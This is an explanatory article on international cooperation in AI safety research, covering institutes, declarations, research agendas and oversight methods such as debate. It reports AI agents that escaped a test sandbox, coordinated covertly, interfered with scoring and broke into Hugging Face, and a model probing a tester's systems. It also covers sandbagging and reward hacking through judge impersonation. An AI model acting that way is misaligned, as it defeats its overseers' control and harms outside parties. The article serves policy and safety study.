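# International research cooperation on technical safeguards and oversight for advanced AI

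## The risks, the methods and the public bodies involved

International research cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments and the scientists they fund on methods to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm and to keep it under human control. Governments cooperate by agreeing on research priorities, paying into common funds, testing the same AI models and sharing what they learn. The first public institutes for this work date from November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The work is still small compared with the AI industry, and companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, investment in capabilities still outpaces investment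 in safety.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that developers usually create by training it on data. An AI system is a model with the parts around it, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is a system that makes plans and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It may create files, use websites or hand tasks to other agents.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
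|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 |
| Compute | The computing power that goes into training or running AI models, in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours | 1,000 chips that run for a day supply 24,000 chip-hours |
| Safeguard | A technical measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system, whether from misuse or from the system's own behaviour | A filter that blocks requests for help with malware |
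| Oversight method | A technique by which people, often with the help of software, judge or correct what an AI system does | A second model reads an agent's logs and passes suspicious steps to a human reviewer |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend | Training a coding agent to report that a task is impossible instead of faking a result |
| AI control | Measures that aim to keep a system safe even if it is not aligned | Cutting the same coding agent off from the internet |
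| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do | Giving a model known software flaws and counting how many it turns into working attacks |

The meanings of "control" and "verification" vary between documents. Casper and Mindermann use "control" for any monitoring of a finished system or intervention in it, whether or not the system is aligned. They use "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, whereas in agreements between states it means checking that a partner has kept its commitments.

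An evaluation supplies evidence that others can act on, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises what government testers agree on. Testers should decide what they are evaluating for before they design the test, because the purpose determines how hard they try to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. A tester who wants to know the worst that a criminal could get out of a model tries to elicit its best performance, while a ministry that wants to buy the model for office work cares more about how it performs in ordinary use.

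### Misuse, loss of control and failures of containment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest official survey of AI risk. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in a publication also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, lists the survey's categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as those to the labour market. Public programmes on safeguards and oversight concentrate on misuse, loss of control, and failures of security and containment, and mostly leave the labour market to others.

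Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Casper and Mindermann report that models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently bypass the models' safeguards. New models have also raised the number of real vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A high benchmark score does not show that a model would enable a real attack, and Casper and Mindermann warn that laboratory tests predict real-world behaviour poorly. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so a safeguard that works only while a company hosts the model may delay misuse by only about that long.

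The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This can happen without an ill-intentioned user. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. According to Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, people could lose control of a system if it has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue that goal and operates where nothing prevents it from doing so. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's reasoning that greater competence often reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but can make things worse when a system's actions work together towards a goal its user did not intend, because the system gets better at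 reaching that goal.

A failure of security or containment is a failure of the barriers around a system: network isolation, passwords, monitoring. It can occur with a perfectly obedient model, for instance when a thief copies its parameters. A misaligned action can equally occur with the barriers intact. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an event that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient and then never ran them. Government laboratories face the containment problem too. UK AISI said in July 2026 that a model under test had tried to hack the institute's own testing systems, without doing damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*

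### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The episode has shaped most of what governments have since said about loss of control.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, explains in a note on the incident that the benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working exploits. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, according to GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The Indian Express' *How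 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that the agents found a way to communicate, divided the work, tried to interfere with the scoring and got onto the internet, where many reached Hugging Face in search of anything that would help with the test.

Early accounts of the attack on Hugging Face described one or two agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, an outside research institute that reviewed the incident, counted about 700 that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. METR also counted about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps. It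 placed the wider pattern of behaviour, which included cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it, between May and July.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The company detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. When Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack code. Hugging Face staff instead reconstructed more than 17,000 attacker actions with an open-weight model on their own machines, according to IMDA.

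How much the incident proves is debatable. On the mildest reading, OpenAI ran a hacking test with the safety filters off and poor security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this reading, and calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. OpenAI described the actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, which fits both readings because an agent can have a misaligned goal without malice. Better security would probably have kept these agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the tendency to cheat. UK AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in capability assessments. The incident is therefore good evidence that people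 can lose control of agents for days without noticing, but much weaker evidence about a lasting loss of control, whose probability the Panel declines to estimate.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the world knew of the break-in only because two companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier risks would have required them to tell even a government. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. It asks for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared incident reports. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders initially supported it, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay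 Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported support from 26 countries four days later. The call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China has joined it.

### Why states pay for the research

Countries have an economic reason to fund safety research together, because the results are hard for any one of them to keep to itself. Suppose a method for catching deceptive agents costs £10 million to develop and would spare each of five countries £4 million in expected damage. Together they would gain £20 million, but no country would gain enough to pay for the work alone. In general, research is worth doing for the group when the members' combined benefits exceed the cost (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c), but a member acting alone pays only when its own benefit exceeds the cost (bᵢ > c). Much useful research meets the first condition but not the second.

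Companies are in the same position. A developer that pays for a safeguard bears the whole cost, while rivals and the public get much of the benefit. But customers do pay for some kinds of safety. Casper and Mindermann note that doubts about reliability and security hold back the adoption of agents, so developers have a commercial motive to work on both. Some developers also fund outside research, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers of the international fund in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Public money is most clearly useful for safeguards that win no customers, such as protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

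A harder objection is that a lack of research may not be the problem. Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods achieve little unless developers have incentives to adopt them. This is surely right for network isolation and password handling, where a grant programme is a poor substitute for a rule. It is less convincing for the agents' own behaviour, because a regulator cannot require a method that nobody has invented. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the UN panel's preliminary report as saying that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will not violate instructions.

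States also need people who understand the technology. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the same preliminary report. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* adds that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. A ministry without its own researchers has to trust the developer's account. Funding research is one way to train and keep researchers, but they also need computing power. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries.

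### Why they might cooperate, and what holds them back

In the example above, five countries that contribute £2 million each all end up £2 million better off. Sharing costs is the simplest reason to cooperate, but sharing evidence may matter more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Rivals can also benefit from cooperating. Casper and Mindermann compare them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still exchange safety information because any crash frightens passengers around the world. They say competitors could share risk thresholds, evaluations and risk-management standards, among other things, while giving up little.

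The first obstacle is that every member has a reason to promise more research than it delivers, and research is difficult to inspect from outside. In the same example, if one of the five countries keeps its £2 million and the others cover the shortfall, that country gains £4 million and the others gain only £1.5 million each.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A useful report on how a model breaks into computers also helps people who want to do the same, and government testers told UK AISI that what they should share remains an open question. Companies guard their training methods as commercial secrets. Some safety work also makes a model more capable, so a government may fear that it is subsidising a competitor. The aviation comparison is weakest here, because a report on a cracked wing is of very little use to a rival air force.

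### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before release, studies their risks and possible safeguards, and tells ministers what it finds. None of the first institutes had a regulator's power to keep a model off the market. Governments have largely not built review systems for AI like those for medicines or cars, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) points out. The institutes' influence depends on their expertise and on the access that developers grant them. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it has priority access to top models.

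The British institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. In November of that year Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the participants commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs. Britain and the United States announced institutes around the time of the summit, and Japan opened one in February 2024.

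By the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments were discussing how to connect their AI safety institutes rather than whether to have them. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent there to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and six months later governments founded the network of institutes that now runs joint tests. The emphasis has since shifted along with the institutes' names. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's title, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

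### The decisions a government faces

A government that wants to take part must first agree on a research agenda with its partners. It then decides which safeguards and oversight methods to fund, and how much to spend through its own national programme and through a joint fund. Once there are models and methods to test, it must arrange tests that give comparable results in several countries, then decide what to tell allies and what to tell rivals about the results. After that, it has to check whether its partners did the research they promised. If an agreement also covers how much compute a country uses or what it trains, the country's claims about these must be checked too.

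## Agreeing on a common research agenda

A research agenda is a list of problems that its backers want researchers to work on next. An international agenda needs someone to draft it, others to accept it, and someone to pay for the work. Scientists have written the detailed lists of AI safety problems, usually without funding to offer. Governments have the money, but they have mostly signed short declarations that mention research in general terms. They have also commissioned long reviews that summarise what researchers know about the risks and leave ministers to choose a response.

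### Priority lists by scientists

The best-known list is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper et al., 2025), which came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Eight researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore prepared a draft, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists by UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Much of the content was therefore already familiar to the people who would have to agree to it. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented over several rounds, and the drafters looked for points with broad support.

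This way of working brought together an unusual mix of contributors. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, as did researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Nobody from the US federal government is listed. All the contributors took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers to anything. The procedure probably also favours long lists, because participants can add a colleague's topic without giving anything up, whereas cutting it starts an argument.

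Tegmark and colleagues leave out research on AI policy and divide the technical work into three areas:

- *Risk assessment* is about finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting, metrology (the science of making measurements precise and repeatable) and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
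- *Development* is about building systems that are trustworthy from the start. Researchers specify what the system should do, design it accordingly and then verify the result.
- *Control* covers monitoring and intervention once a system is finished, and in 2025 it also took in monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and research on how society can cope with failures.

The boundaries between research areas depend on what counts as the system. For example, an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a control placed around the system if the system is the language model alone, but building the filter is development if it counts as part of the system. Two ministries could file the same grant under different headings. This does no harm in a reading list, but it would matter a great deal if the ministries had promised each other to spend a certain amount on each area.

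The second conference, in May 2026, produced the updated consensus by Casper and Mindermann. Its 14-member steering committee included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The largest structural change was making societal resilience a fourth area rather than a subsection of control, because the number of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

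Three priorities stand out in the update. The first is research on preventing and recovering from misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. The second is safety for open-weight models, where careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release. The third concerns models that can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model may understate its harmful abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or hide its misalignment. Because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, Casper and Mindermann also want methods for checking the AI overseers.

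The most useful part for officials may be a short note that sorts the research into seven policy areas. Under cyber misuse, for example, it lists harder tests of offensive ability, tools that help defenders patch software faster, monitoring that can spot many agents working together, and shared reports of serious incidents. It describes the science on child safety as comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption as the bottleneck. A ministry that cares most about child safety should probably work on standards and enforcement before funding another research programme.

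Casper and Mindermann state that their paper is a scientific consensus, not a policy document. None of the contributors had the authority to commit funding. The paper does not rank its seven research areas, so a government that can afford only two has to decide for itself which to fund.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of smaller meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced shorter statements with more ambitious proposals. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the Venice meeting in September 2024. Participants proposed global AI safety and verification funds, with contributions from states, philanthropists and companies. The funds would pay for independent safety research and methods of checking claims about AI systems without exposing their developers' secrets. An earlier statement, from 2023, called for developers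 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Venice proposal at least says who might pay. Its signatories, who were individuals, as in Singapore, wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. They named no sum for the first year and no institution to hold the money, so a finance ministry would have had to design the fund before acting on the proposal.

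### Reviews of the evidence

An evidence review, by contrast, assesses what researchers have established about a risk and how firmly, and research topics emerge from the gaps. The main example is the International AI Safety Report 2026 by Bengio and colleagues. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it, and its recommended citation lists more than 90 names. Governments nominated advisers, but the report contains no policy recommendations. Casper and Mindermann describe their own text as a complement to the report that focuses on the research agenda.

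The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate, from the General Assembly, and published its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the loss of human control, in September 2026. The panel warns about deceptive agents, which is a reason to research training methods as well as better security. It also points out that each country sees only some of the incidents, which supports pooling incident data. Accepting these points does not commit a government to funding the work.

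Many of the same people wrote these four documents, so their shared priorities are weaker evidence than if four groups had reached them separately. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on both Singapore committees. Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the Venice meeting, served on the 2026 Singapore steering committee and appear among the contributors to the report by Bengio and colleagues. Casper and Mindermann wrote for both texts. The 2025 Singapore list also started from the first safety report.

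However, the safety report's contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is a normal technology that will spread through the economy slowly. A review that has to satisfy both them and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, is likely to make cautious claims.

### The Call for Control

Political declarations are signed by people who control budgets. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and its official page, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 names as of 21 September. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the names represent the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore,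 South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open to others, which may explain why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries from a Dutch government page a day later.

The same article notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers, have since agreed to talk to each other about AI.

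The Call is thin as a research agenda. The leaders want testing, independent evaluation, shared incident reports and common standards, and they want countries in every region to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Scientific capacity is the closest of these to a research item, but the Call doesn't specify an amount of funding, a date or a responsible body for it.

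Any funding comes from national budgets. Karadeglija reports that when journalists asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, money that would be there without the Call.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, President Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, and this time companies signed alongside governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is dated 9 November, and other governments call the same text the Paris Declaration.

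It is unclear exactly who signed, because the published lists differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), an official page of 10 November, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian prime minister's office lists only six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Canadian list also includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four other organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

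One explanation is that the Dutch government counted everyone who took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises the French presidency's account of the meeting, lists the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain among the participants. Alternatively, the three countries may have signed after Canada published its list, but then the later Dutch page should also include Sakana AI, and it doesn't. Only the six states on both lists can safely be counted as signatories. The difference matters because Britain and Japan run two of the oldest AI safety institutes and would have much of the evidence that the signatories promise to share.

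BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the United States, China, Google and Meta as non-signatories. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but did not sign.

The Paris text is closer to a research agenda than the Call for Control is. Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They single out misuse for cyber operations and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. They expect the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government institutes, to help make results comparable. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting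 down models they control, including during training and internal use.

Much of the declaration's wording is conditional. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could comply without changing what it does. The signatories recognise the value of stronger arrangements for incident reports and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué set neither a timetable nor sanctions. The declaration itself contains no budget.

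### What it would take to check one promise

The declaration's most concrete promise is a shared repository that anyone can read. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* says this would be useful because comparable results would clarify the cryptic warnings that companies often give about their own models.

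If a parliamentary committee asked in November 2027 whether the signatories had kept this promise, it could not get an answer with the present wording. The table lists the relevant phrases and gives an example of an addition that would make each one checkable.

| Phrase in the declaration | What it leaves open | A possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| "our evaluations" | Whether companies' internal tests count, or only those of state institutes, and for which models | Every safety evaluation of a frontier model that a signatory runs or pays for |
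| "non-sensitive findings" | Who decides what is sensitive, and how much stays secret | A public register of all evaluations, including the secret ones, and an outside reviewer who inspects a sample of those |
| "standardized format" | Which format | A named body specifies the fields: model version, task, elicitation effort, result and margin of error |
| "publicly accessible shared repository" | Who hosts it, who pays and when it opens | A host, a yearly contribution from each signatory and an opening date of 1 July 2027 |
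| "This could encompass" | Whether any particular content is compulsory | A minimum list, such as test protocols and results |
| No phrase about timing | How long a signatory may wait | Publication within 60 days of the end of a test |

The register matters most because it shows how many evaluations a developer has completed. Suppose a developer completes 40 evaluations of a new model and publishes six. Visitors to the repository cannot tell that there are 34 others. The developer has promised to publish every evaluation except those that an independent reviewer agrees to withhold. If the reviewer agrees to withhold ten, the developer should have published 30, so it has done a fifth of what it promised. The public can work this out only if the register gives the number completed and the reviewer gives the number withheld.

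Without these numbers, the repository might reward selective publication. A developer that publishes 30 results, some of them alarming, looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes six reassuring ones. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, and their editors responded by refusing to publish any trial that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. An AI register could work the same way, with each evaluation entered before the testers know the result.

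Even with a register, a signatory state that runs no evaluations would have nothing to publish and would comply automatically, so a country's promise to share results is weak evidence of how much research it does. But for Britain, the promise could cover UK AISI's large output, which is one reason it matters whether Britain signed.

### Should governments sign loose texts?

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris, complained that the declaration is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk. CeSIA (2025) had already launched a campaign for an international agreement on "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or that developers must never do with them. ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025)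 describes the demand as a binding treaty under which developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before selling it, as makers of medicines do. When delegations from more than 80 countries met at the New Delhi summit in 2026, CeSIA titled its newsletter on the final declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, has a slightly different complaint. He told Global News that promises like those in the Paris text have failed before when no regulator followed them up, though he had no objection to the text itself. This seems the better diagnosis. At least for the repository, a host and a reviewer would help more than stronger wording.

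There is still a reasonable case for starting with a loose text. Countries regulate AI differently, and a precise text would force them to settle those differences first. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Loose texts have also led to real work before. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, but the summit led to the scientific report that Bengio chairs, and the Seoul statement of intent led to the network of institutes.

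In both of those cases, though, somebody had a defined job after the summit. Bengio had a report to write, and the institutes had staff who could start meeting. Nobody is responsible for the Paris repository yet. If the signatories assign that responsibility within a few months, the loose wording will have been a sensible way to begin.

The evidence is poor for the other common argument for loose wording, that it attracts more signatories. The United States and China stayed out of both declarations of autumn 2026, although neither text would have bound them. Google and Meta didn't sign in Paris, but in September they had signed a White House accord that was also voluntary, so they can't have been objecting to voluntary promises as such. A weaker Paris text would probably not have brought them in, so the drafters may have been able to agree on more specific wording with those who did sign.

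### The letter on containment, and LeCun's objection

Between the two declarations, on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for much stricter measures in an open letter on AI systems with strong hacking abilities. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. They also want frontier models to start out air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) and under independent oversight. They argue that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, and ask developers and testers to adopt high-assurance containment at once while governments work out the formal regime.

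The letter is narrower than the Singapore lists and easier to act on. An inspector can check whether a test machine has a network connection, which is far simpler than checking whether a laboratory has made progress on alignment. An air gap would also have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face in July. But not every government thinks a new body is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

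Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long rejected the reasoning behind proposals of this kind. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive and would help the largest companies keep out competitors. He also doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he compared the demand for ways to control superhuman AI with asking engineers in 1925 to make long-distance passenger jets safe. He argued that they could not have done it because nobody had yet invented the jet engine, and that safety came later through years of engineering on real aircraft.

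LeCun's comparison is a fair warning about parts of the research agenda. Nobody can test an oversight method on a system that does not exist, and some of the money for such work will go to problems that never arise in the expected form. The comparison is less persuasive against the October letter, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face already exist. They were built on language models of the kind he considers a dead end, and they did damage without human-level intelligence. He could still answer that the July break-in calls for ordinary computer security, not an international authority. The letter's main technical demand, an air gap, is indeed an ordinary security measure.

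The harder research problem is deciding what evidence is enough to justify connecting an air-gapped model to the internet. Developers will eventually want to connect each model, because customers pay for agents that can use the internet. The decision would rest largely on evaluations, and some models can already recognise when they are being evaluated.

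## Choosing which safeguards and oversight methods to fund

If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, its developers need another way to catch or prevent harm. Public funders mainly support research on five approaches: debate between AI systems, tools that read a model's internal state, monitoring of its written reasoning, mathematical proof, and safeguards against misuse. Some already protect products in everyday use, while others are closer to pure mathematics and may take years to become useful.

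A single fund can support a wide range of approaches. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

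Public money also funds research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are not aligned. In the same round, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues won a grant to study how rules and incentives, including limits on what an AI system remembers, could help people align and control it. Control research is a hedge for funders because it stays useful if alignment research fails.

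### Debate before a weaker judge

Developers train most chatbots partly on ratings that people or other models give their answers. The ratings help only if the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. One of the oldest proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues described in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which one wins the reward. Its proponents hope that lying will be a losing strategy, because the opponent is capable enough to find the lie and point it out to the judge.

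A result from complexity theory explains much of the appeal of debate. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in a class called NP using a written proof from a single adviser. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a complicated board game under perfect play.

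In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI, Google DeepMind and two universities worked out how much of such a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the answer depends on a computation with m elementary steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits: log₂ m for Bob's pointer, and three for Alice's result at that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript of more than a million. The researchers also proved that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

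The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads a step. Real debaters can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice breaks a question into many smaller ones and gets one wrong, but neither debater can feasibly find out which, even if Bob is sure the argument is flawed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob instead give a probability for each of Alice's claims. If she makes 1,000 claims and one is false, he can rate each of them 99.9% likely to be true. These ratings are nearly right for almost every claim, and together they imply that the argument contains about one error.

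In the most encouraging experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the judge read an answer from one copy of the model, called Alice, and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy, called Bob, criticised the answer first. The judge voted eight times on each answer, so six votes for Alice gave Alice a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

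Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, a behaviour known as reward hacking. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The gain is small, but the stability is valuable. On a task without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

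The experiment worked only after some adjustment. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations, though giving Alice an extra round to reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak. Mathematics problems have definite answers, unlike most of the questions people would want this kind of help with.

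*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests of debate on programming and logic puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, without any training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique, so developers may be able to save money by skipping the later rounds. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could cheaply check whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

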